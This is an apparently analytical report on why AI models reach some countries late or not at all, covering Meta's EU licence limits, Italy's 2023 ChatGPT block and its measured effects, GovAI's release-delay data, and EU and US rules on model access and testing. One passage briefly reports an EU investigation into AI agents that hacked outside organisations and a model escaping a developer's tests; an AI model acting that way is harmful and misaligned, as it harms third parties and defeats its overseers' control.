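ChatGPT was unavailable in China more or less from the start, but developers there could still reach OpenAI's models through the API until July 2024 (Brandom, 2024, *OpenAI Cuts Its Last and Most Important Link to China*). People in China could therefore use OpenAI's models inside other developers' products. OpenAI had never officially offered the API in China, and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that developers reached it through proxies, which are servers in other countries that pass requests on. OpenAI announced that it would tighten its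 blocks from 9 July 2024.

### Meta's licence for multimodal Llama models

People run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer cannot check a user's address each time they run one. A regional limit therefore depends mainly on the licence. For multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* states that the licence rights "are not being granted to you if you are an individual domiciled in" the EU, or a company with its principal place of business there. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3 contain the same restriction.

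The exclusion depends more on who uses the model than on where it runs. The table is based on Meta's explanations in the FAQ and on its developer site.

| Person or company | Use of multimodal Llama models |
|---|---|
| A start-up based in France | Not allowed |
| A student living in Spain, for a private project | Not allowed |
| Someone living in Spain whose direct employer is a US company | Allowed for that job only |
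| A US company selling an app in the EU | Allowed |
| An EU customer of that app | Allowed |

Meta's restriction on EU use exempts text-only models. When the user ptrdvn asked on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta replied that Llama 3.3 70B is text only. Both released Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the restriction covers them. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Meta had released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, which is true for people who build with the models but not for people who use the resulting products.

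Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal AI models in the EU, and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It still planned to release them in the UK, which has similar data protection laws, so the wording of those laws cannot be the whole reason. Regulators may apply them differently, and the EU also has laws on AI and large platforms that the UK does not have.

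The restriction is easy to break in private. According to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Hugging Face blocks downloads of these models from the EU. People can get round the block with a VPN or a friend's copy, and nothing in the file checks who is running it. A company can't break the restriction as easily, because investors and large customers often ask to see its licences. The exclusion therefore hurts European start-ups the most, and their customers can buy a product built on the same model from an American competitor.

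### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after it had responded to the authority's concerns. The block was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could use it to measure what people lose with a chatbot. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere:

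effect = (Italy during − Italy before) − (other countries during − other countries before)

For example, if output fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% in France because of Easter, the estimated effect of the block would be a fall of 6 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the block, output in Italy would have changed as it did in the other countries.

An early estimate of the loss comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. For two business days, the daily chance that a user published a release, meaning a finished version of a program, fell by half, from about 2.4% to 1.2%. This happened only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their other activity did not change significantly.

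Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper in 2024 with a study of more than 36,000 users, which added Spain to the comparison. It covered four working days before the block and four after. Overall, Italians were about as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but they closed about a third fewer issues, which are faults or tasks logged for a project. Among less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The rise was largest on the second day and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that it had distracted them.

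Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the whole month and found the opposite for beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 8 working days | 16 weeks, 4 of them during the block |
| Measure of output | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
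| Change for all users | Not significant | −6.4% |
| Change for less experienced users | About +8% | −15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to reveal the effect, because software projects have longer cycles. That cannot be the whole explanation, since their estimates show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week. The difference between the two studies' measures probably matters more. A programmer who made two contributions in a day instead of five would show no change in the first study and a large fall in the second. The groups of beginners also differ, as Bonabi and colleagues used only the newest quarter of accounts.

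A modest loss over the month seems likely, but the effect on beginners is still unclear. The average loss was small. Italian users made about six contributions a week, so a 6.4% drop is about one contribution every two and a half weeks. In the second and third weeks, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Both studies cover only public projects and count activity, which is a weak measure of how useful the code was.

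*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss in finance. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign that investors had poorer information. An earlier version, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap widened most for companies that few analysts followed.

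According to Mirova, an asset manager, that earlier version also found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%. Lost work during the block can hardly explain a gap that large, since even losing 6.4% of output for four weeks would reduce a year's output by only 0.5%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban, or something else may have moved the prices.

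### How Italians got round the block

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked for signs of people bypassing the block. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. These searches don't show how many people used a VPN, and daily figures for VPN use were not available. Figures were available for Tor, a network that hides a user's address. The number of Italians entering it through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

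The studies therefore measure the effect of a block that some users could get around, and users would probably have lost more under a complete one. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, so the block may have been more effective in offices than at home. Kreitmeir and Raschky also name the chatbots Bard and Claude as substitutes, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe by then.

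What excluded users lose today depends much more on which other models they can use. AI models now do far more of a programmer's work than ChatGPT did in 2023, so losing access to all of them would be much worse than losing ChatGPT was then. But a user who loses one model loses only the difference between it and the best one left. Someone who could still use Gemini 4 Carbon would lose little without Neon, which is almost equally capable. But a security team without access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 could not buy anything comparable.

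Jackson reports that Sébastien Pant of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argued that "consumers are not missing out" on AI products whose makers cannot promise that the products are legal. His argument is fair for a product that misuses personal data, but less convincing for multimodal Llama models, which European consumers can use anyway in products from foreign companies.

### Launching in a few countries as a test

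A launch in one or two countries could serve as a test stage. Its advantage over a limited preview is that the developer does not choose the users, so they include careless people and some who intend harm. If something goes wrong, the developer can withdraw the model from one country instead of a hundred. But an attacker abroad can use a VPN from the first day, so a regional launch limits accidents much better than it limits deliberate misuse.

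The results of a launch in one country may not apply to the next. If the model behaves differently in different languages, the developer has to calculate the 3/n limit on the rate of an unseen failure separately for each language, where n is the number of sessions in that language. For example, if a failure does not appear in the first million sessions of a UK launch, nearly all of them in English, the limit of about 3 in a million applies only to English.

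| Language | Sessions in the UK | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per 100,000 sessions after a wider launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 980,000 | 0.0003% | Fewer than 1 |
| Polish | 5,000 | 0.06% | Up to 60 |
| Maltese | 50 | 6% | Up to 6,000 |

Safeguards will probably work less well in Polish or Maltese than in English. Models learn from much less text in those languages, and a classifier that has seen few harmful requests in a language is more likely to miss them. Running the UK stage for longer would help little, because Maltese sessions would still be rare. The developer would learn more by paying native speakers to attack the model before launch.

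Faults can also depend on local law and circumstances. Denying the Holocaust, for example, is legal in the United States but a crime in Germany. A model that gives suicidal users an American helpline number may pass every test in the United States but fail to help one in Italy. A developer would therefore learn more from a first stage in Ireland, Japan and Brazil than from one of the same size in the United States alone.

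Google did not describe leaving some countries out of Bard's Gemini launch as part of a test, but Italy's block on ChatGPT worked as an unplanned one. ChatGPT had been public for four months when the Italian regulator objected to OpenAI's use of personal data, and OpenAI responded within four weeks. The same data protection law applies throughout the EU, so what OpenAI learned was also relevant in France and Spain, but much less so in the United States.

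### Whether regulators can test models that are not on sale at home

A government may need to test a model that nobody in the country can buy, because an attacker elsewhere could use it against the country's hospitals or power stations. The UK has arranged such testing by agreement with developers. Its AI Security Institute was among the few bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview early, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. CEPS reports that the institute found the model completed expert-level security tasks more than 70% of the time.

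The EU waited much longer. In May 2026 Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems when European bodies used the model. American restrictions on foreign users interrupted access later that month.

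On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. If the head start were six and a half months, as in the earlier example, a defender who started on 10 September would finish about three months too late.

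OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to give ENISA access. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had also received the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), so it had a strong security model while it waited for Anthropic's.

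Access to one version does not guarantee access to the next. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that ENISA did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, and that the British institute had not received it either, according to an insider. A regulator that must negotiate for each version may still be testing an old one when the developer's partners are already using a newer one.

The AI Act has let the European Commission demand access to models since 2 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public less than six weeks later. The new power may have helped secure that access, but the talks had begun months before, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

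How far this power reaches is also uncertain. The AI Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, so the Commission has a stronger case for a model sold there than for one kept out of Europe. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a developer's tests, and lawyers disagree about the law's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the law does not cover such models, a developer that leaves Europe out of a launch may also avoid having to let the Commission test the model.

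Testing also takes staff and equipment. ENISA and the European Commission's research centre plan to finish a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of 2026. The Commission expects a broader European capacity for evaluating models to start operating in 2027. It is also preparing guidance to help public bodies and companies get access to advanced models.

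## Whether European regulation delays releases

European data protection law has delayed some AI models, but most releases since 2018 reached Europe at the same time as the United States, and no public release in early 2026 was delayed there. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

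Companies usually blame one of three EU laws when they launch late in Europe. The UK is a useful comparison because it kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but never adopted the other two laws.

| Law | What it covers | How it can delay a launch | Best-known case | Does the UK have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | The company is unsure whether it may train on people's posts or photos | Meta AI | Yes, in nearly the same form |
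| DMA | The largest digital platforms | A new feature may have to work with rivals' products | Apple Intelligence | No, though a UK law on platforms took effect in 2025 |
| AI Act | AI systems and models | The developer has to finish documents and risk tests first | None well documented | No |

### How GovAI counted delays and judged their causes

GovAI used the United States as its baseline. A model counts as delayed if it reached the EU or the UK later than the US, and as not released if it never got there. The headline rate combines the two, so a model that arrived ten weeks late counts the same as one that never arrived.

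A delay can also affect only some ways of using a model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in the US on 4 March 2024 but did not open its web app to people in the EU until 14 May, 71 days later. European programmers could use the model through the API from the first day, so companies there could build products on it before the web app was available.

For each delay or non-release, GovAI searched public sources for the most likely reason. It calls its conclusions tentative, and a "primary" cause need not be the only one. For example, a company might be both short of servers and worried about a regulator.

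GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases across 375 releases, but this total almost certainly counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both the EU and the UK. The EU's 11% rate accounts for about 41 of the 68, and the UK's 7% rate accounts for the other 27 or so. The number of separate models is therefore well below 68.

### One release in nine

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
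| Delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The ranking in the third row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Europeans who wanted the best model available have therefore seldom had to wait for it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim at the start of *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) that data protection rules are "stalling AI adoption". But GovAI measured when models became available, and adoption also depends on prices, skills and demand.

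Meta's high rate pulls up the average. If Meta made a quarter of the 375 releases, or about 94, it would account for 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the other three companies would have 17 cases among 281 releases, a rate of 6%. The real split may be different, but the rate for customers of OpenAI or Anthropic is clearly below the 11% average.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation. It attributes nine others mainly to something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that was not ready. The remaining three are in neither group, probably because the public record did not show one main cause. If regulation was the main cause of all three, its share would rise to 87%.

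Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Images, sound and live video faced more obstacles than text, probably because a developer can remove names and addresses from text fairly easily, while a face or a voice identifies someone by itself. This pattern is consistent with Meta's decision to license its multimodal Llama models to developers in the UK but not in the EU, and it may explain part of the gap between Meta's two rates.

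Delays became less common over the eight years. GovAI suggests one reason is that the companies grew from research groups into businesses with legal departments and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators also clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Both changes happened over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show which mattered more.

The absence of delays in early 2026 is encouraging but covers only five months. At the eight-year average of 47 releases a year, that period would contain about 20 releases. If the true rate of delays were still 11%, the chance of seeing none among 20 releases would be 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. Developers now release models more often than in 2018, so the real chance is probably smaller. But one legal worry can delay several models at once, which makes a period without delays more likely to occur by luck.

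The count also leaves out models that developers never offered to the public anywhere. In the same five months, OpenAI and Anthropic gave GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos only to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns, including the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, may now limit Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does.

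### Whether to believe the companies

A company that launches late in Europe has reasons to blame the law, because doing so pressures politicians to relax it and sounds better than admitting that the product was unfinished. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that companies hold products back on purpose to undermine the rules. The companies say they are only being careful.

GovAI relied on public sources, many of them written by companies, so its figures may include some of this bias. As a rough estimate, if regulation was the main cause in 82% of cases, and that share was the same in both markets, it delayed about 9% of releases to the EU. If companies' explanations were false in half of the cases attributed to regulation, that figure would fall to about 4.5%, and regulation would be the main cause in only 28 of the 68 cases (41%).

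Public statements can also understate the effect of regulation. When Google left Europe out of the launch of Gemini Pro in Bard in December 2023, its posts gave no reason. A company in talks with a regulator may prefer not to mention them, so a researcher who relies on public statements could miss a delay that the law caused.

The UK's record is evidence that doesn't depend on what companies say. If every model that came late to the UK also came late to the EU, about 27 of the EU's 41 delays occurred in both places. The DMA and the AI Act can hardly explain those 27, because neither applied in the UK. If companies had planned a single launch for all of Europe, EU rules could have delayed the UK too, but then the UK would have been late in all 41 cases. Language can't explain most of the shared delays either. Google, for example, left the UK out of its English-only launch of Gemini Pro in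 Bard. The most obvious difference between the UK and EU and most of the countries in that launch is the data protection law that the UK and EU share.

The remaining 14 or so cases, in which only the EU waited, are harder to explain. GovAI thinks that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied. Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta’s Next Major AI Models*, citing Axios, quotes a Meta representative's 2024 complaint that regulators in Europe "take much longer to interpret existing laws" than those elsewhere. But the EU also has 24 official languages, and a company may reasonably want its product to work in more than one of them before launching there, so only some of these cases are good evidence against EU regulators.

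The data can also miss delays because they cover only four companies and only models. They exclude Apple and Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant for Windows also came late to the EU, according to Xataka On. They can also miss delays to features built on a model. Jackson reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, arrived in Europe nine months after the US and in April 2025 worked in only eight member states. The model behind them could have been on sale in all 27 throughout. For someone who uses AI mainly through a phone or a search engine, delays have been more common than one in nine.

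### The GDPR and the eighteen-month wait for Meta AI

The GDPR does not require a company to get approval before it launches a chatbot. It sets conditions, and a regulator can act afterwards if the company has not met them. A developer that wants to train a model on personal data has to deal with several of these conditions:

- It needs a legal basis, a reason that the law accepts for using the data. Developers usually claim a "legitimate interest", which means that their need for the data outweighs the effect on the people concerned.
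- It must let people object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion. This is difficult after training, because a model does not keep each person's data in a separate place.
- If the use is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the company must assess that risk in writing beforehand.

Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission usually leads their cases. Google postponed Bard in 2023 after the Irish regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, and Bard took about two months to reach the EU. This case is stronger evidence than most because the regulator itself had objected publicly.

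Meta AI, the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger, took much longer to reach Europe. Meta launched it in the US in September 2023. In June 2024, Meta was about to start training its models on the public posts of European Facebook and Instagram users. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and shortly afterwards the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed, and said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for now because an assistant trained without local data would be second-rate. noyb answered that Meta could train on the posts of anyone who consented, but had chosen not to ask.

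Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, 18 months after its US launch. Meta said the model behind it had not been trained on EU users' data. Meta had called such a product second-rate in June 2024, nine months before launching it. The regulator's request stopped Meta from training on that data but did not forbid an assistant trained on other data, so at least part of the delay was Meta's choice.

The UK case took less time. Meta paused training there too in June 2024, announced in September, after talks with the British regulator, that it would resume, and launched the assistant in October. In the EU, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a common view. The board answered in December 2024 that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model, depending on the case, and Meta announced in April 2025 that it would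 resume training on European posts. Regulators took about three months in the UK and about ten in the EU to settle much the same question under nearly the same law, which supports GovAI's point about slow clarification.

The size of the possible fine may explain why Meta waits more often than the others. A GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore grows with the company's total revenue, while a delay costs it only the income from one product. The table compares two imaginary companies for which a three-month delay would lower the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point.

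| | Advertising company with a free assistant | AI company with a paid chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| Largest fine | $8 billion | $800 million |
| Value of the lower risk | $80 million | $8 million |
| EU income lost in three months | $20 million | $200 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Launch |

The first company gains $60 million by waiting, and the second loses $192 million. Real companies also weigh their reputation and the risk of losing users to a competitor. Still, the example shows how the same law can lead an advertising company to hold back a product that an AI company would release at once. Clearer rules would reduce the legal risk without any delay, so both companies could launch.

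### The DMA and Apple Intelligence

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control platforms other businesses depend on. Apple is one because of the iPhone. A gatekeeper must let rivals' products work with its operating system as well as its own products do. If the iPhone's assistant can read a user's messages and act inside other apps, a competing assistant may be entitled to the same access.

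In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU customers that year. It blamed "regulatory uncertainties" created by the Digital Markets Act, and argued that opening the features to rivals could weaken users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that Apple expected the features to restrict competition.

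Apple Intelligence came to iPhones in the US in October 2024 and in the EU five months later, with iOS 18.4 at the end of March 2025. On Macs, it worked in the EU from October. This difference is consistent with Apple's explanation, because the EU had designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA but not the Mac's. Data protection cannot explain the difference, since the GDPR covers Macs and phones alike.

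This does not settle whether the DMA made the wait necessary. The law left Apple free to launch the features and offer rivals the same access, but Apple chose to wait. Most Europeans also lost less than five months, because Apple Intelligence worked only in English until March. The update that brought it to EU iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so a German speaker in Zurich, outside the EU, waited as long for a German version as one in Munich.

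GovAI found no strong evidence that the DMA had delayed any of the 375 releases. This is expected, because the law regulates platforms, and an AI model sold on its developer's website isn't one. The law becomes relevant when a gatekeeper builds a model into a phone, a search engine or a messaging app. Google, Apple and Meta therefore have to consider it whenever they add AI to an existing product, while a company such as Anthropic has little reason to worry about it.

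### The AI Act before August 2026

The AI Act has been debated more than the other two laws but has the fewest recorded delays. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, stresses this result and the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create obstacles.

Timing explains much of it, because the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and so covered only the last ten months of GovAI's data. Any earlier effect had to come from companies preparing in advance. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

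Some commentators still blamed the AI Act. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, attributed Apple's delay to the DMA, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's late launch of a new ChatGPT voice mode to the AI Act. The last attribution is doubtful, because OpenAI brought the voice mode to the EU in October 2024 and the Act's first bans, which cover software that reads people's emotions at work or in schools, applied only from February 2025.

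Fortune (2025) published a similar commentary about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was missing from both the EU and the UK that January. It attributed this, and the late arrivals of Gemini, Copilot, Meta's assistant and Apple's features, to Europe's legal landscape in general. The AI Act did not apply in the UK, so it cannot have been the whole reason there. The listed products ran into different laws, and some of the delays also had commercial causes, which lists like this one obscure.

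The Act can delay a release because a developer must have technical documents, a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of the training data by the time it puts a model on the EU market. Models above the Act's compute threshold also need risk assessments and tests. A developer that finishes its model before its paperwork has to wait or break the law. But the Commission does not have to approve the documents before release, and a company that already publishes a system card has done some of the work. The larger risk is that the Commission later finds a fault, since it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

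### The first months of enforcement

When the Commission's powers began, many developers had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, which was the easiest part of complying. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found obvious gaps in the summaries that existed. Most developers named Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The official template calls for a list of websites that the developer's own software had copied, but no developer provided one.

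Twenty summaries are missing, which suggests that many developers released models in Europe before the summaries were ready. The Act therefore probably affects release dates less than its text implies, though this may change after the first large fine.

None of the main model launches of autumn 2026 repeated the 71-day gap of Claude 3 Opus. GPT-5.6 was available in the EU wherever OpenAI already offered ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic announced Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 as open to everyone. Such announcements do not prove that every feature worked in every member state on the same day.

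Meta's new agent, Muse, did reach the EU late. It can browse the web, manage email, make bookings and keep working in the background. Meta launched it in the US on 8 September 2026, then in Canada, its first market abroad, and in the UK in late November. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

| Market | Approximate wait after the US launch | GDPR or near-copy | DMA and AI Act |
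|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Less than a month | No | No |
| UK | 76 days | Yes | No |
| EU | 90 days | Yes | Yes |

*Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) puts the British release two weeks before the European one. Only those two weeks could be due to laws that the EU has and the UK lacks. The other 76 days are consistent with concern about data protection. Muse can connect to a user's Gmail, calendar and Outlook as well as to Meta's own social networks, and *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes continuing concern about its access to personal data. But the dates are also consistent with an ordinary commercial plan that starts with the nearest market. Meta is still arranging local shopping and travel partners in Europe and plans to bring Muse to its smart glasses there later.

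iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) adds that the EU does not currently treat Muse as a core platform service, the category to which the DMA's duties apply. Meta had also not confirmed whether people could use Muse inside WhatsApp everywhere in the EU. WhatsApp is a gatekeeper service, so if the DMA causes any further delay, it will probably be to that connection rather than to the separate Muse app.

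Even the 90-day wait is a sixth as long as the wait for Meta AI. The 90-day wait might not count at all under GovAI's method, because Muse is an app built on Muse Spark, a model Meta had released earlier.

Withholding a model from Europeans may also become a less useful way to avoid the AI Act. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover some models that a company never releases to the public. If courts agree, a developer with staff or operations in the EU could have to pay much of the cost of complying whether or not it sells the model there, and would then have less reason to delay the sale.

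### The laws that the EU is changing

The Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The part that matters most for release dates would change the GDPR to state that a developer can rely on legitimate interest to train an AI model. Markeviciute reported in July 2026 that the European Parliament was still considering it. The amendments therefore cannot have caused the fall in delays before then, which came from companies and regulators working under the existing text.

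A law may have only a modest effect on future launches, because the data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interest in principle in December 2024. It would be harder to challenge in court than their opinion, which would help a company planning to train on photos or voices. The company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, and regulators in different countries could still disagree about the result.

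The companion changes to the AI Act deal mainly with the timetable for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Enforcement against model makers still starts in August 2026, so the changes offer little relief to a company deciding when to release a frontier model.

The EU is also reviewing its copyright directive and the AI Act's copyright rules to protect authors, and the changes could cause new delays. Markeviciute warns that rigid rules could make the most advanced models harder to get in Europe. A developer that had to license its training data might face a longer delay than any the GDPR has caused, because removing a book from a finished model requires retraining part of it.

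John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable, but they should also consider the benefits of those rules. To end the Italian block, for example, OpenAI had to address the regulator's concerns about personal data. GovAI's figures measure how often Europeans waited, but not what the waiting prevented.

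### What happened to phone apps after the GDPR

A delayed release is easy to see because the product is already available somewhere else, but products that a law kept from launching anywhere are much harder to count. Economists have tried to count such products among phone apps, using the date the GDPR took effect, 25 May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and within a year that number fell by almost a million, or about 32%. The number of new apps per quarter, previously about 200,000, fell by 47.2%.

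Their explanation begins with a developer who compares the money an app should earn, r, with the cost of making it, C₀. The GDPR raises the cost to C₁ and lowers revenue by an amount Δ, for example because users refuse to be tracked for advertising. The developer therefore launches the app only if

r − Δ > C₁

Suppose a developer expects an app to earn €10,000 and cost €9,000 to make. If the law adds €1,000 to the cost and takes €500 from the revenue, the developer would lose €500 and would therefore abandon the app.

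Some of the apps that developers abandon in this way would have become popular, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. From this they estimated that the long-run benefit to consumers would fall by 32%, not counting any value of better privacy.

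Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had blamed the GDPR for a drop in apps that Google caused. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it then carried out the Play Store's first large purge of outdated apps. The number of apps began to drop more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no similar collapse. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to eliminate a third of the world's Android apps.

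The objection is strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the decline in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge could have no effect. Entry began to fall on both platforms before May 2018, which could mean that developers saw the law coming or that the market for apps was filling up. The researchers had no group of unaffected apps that could separate the two explanations, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever the company is based.

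Their survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business in 2019, so it may understate the effect. The answers suggest that the GDPR prevented some launches, though probably far fewer than the collapse in Google's store would imply.

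Little of this applies to frontier models. A few thousand euros can stop someone from releasing a small app, but a company that expects to earn a billion euros in Europe won't abandon a model over a few million in legal costs. It may delay the release until its lawyers finish, which is why the GDPR's effect in GovAI's data is more often a late release, and less often an abandoned one, than it would be among small apps. The main legal problem is also different. App developers lost advertising income when users refused tracking, whereas AI companies were unsure whether they could train on personal data at all.

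Small AI companies have more in common with the app developers. A start-up that wants to adapt an open-weight model to medical records faces legal costs that are large compared with its income, and it can't spread them over hundreds of millions of users. If one in eleven such companies gave up on a finished product, as happened among the German app developers, none of those products would appear in a count of releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

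## Delays caused by the US and Chinese governments

In June 2026, the US government's actions took one of the most capable models on sale off the market worldwide for 19 days and kept another from the general public for 13 days. The government acted through a letter and a request, each addressed to a single company. China, by contrast, has had a standing rule since 2023 that companies must register AI services before opening them to the public, and some products have waited many months.

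### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order that now guides US reviews on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

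1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, sets a threshold using a classified test of hacking ability. Models above it are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
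4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order places the 30 days before the release to partners, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts. If the government used all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it after 44 days.

The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Developers can therefore decline to take part, though Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they cannot opt out of the NSA's work on testing models for hacking ability. The agencies had until 1 August to finish designing the process, so no agreed process existed when the government intervened in two releases in June.

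### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

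Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The usual methods of limiting a launch by country rely on internet addresses, billing details and app stores, which indicate where a user is. They would not have helped, because the restriction covered a German engineer in Texas but not an American in Berlin.

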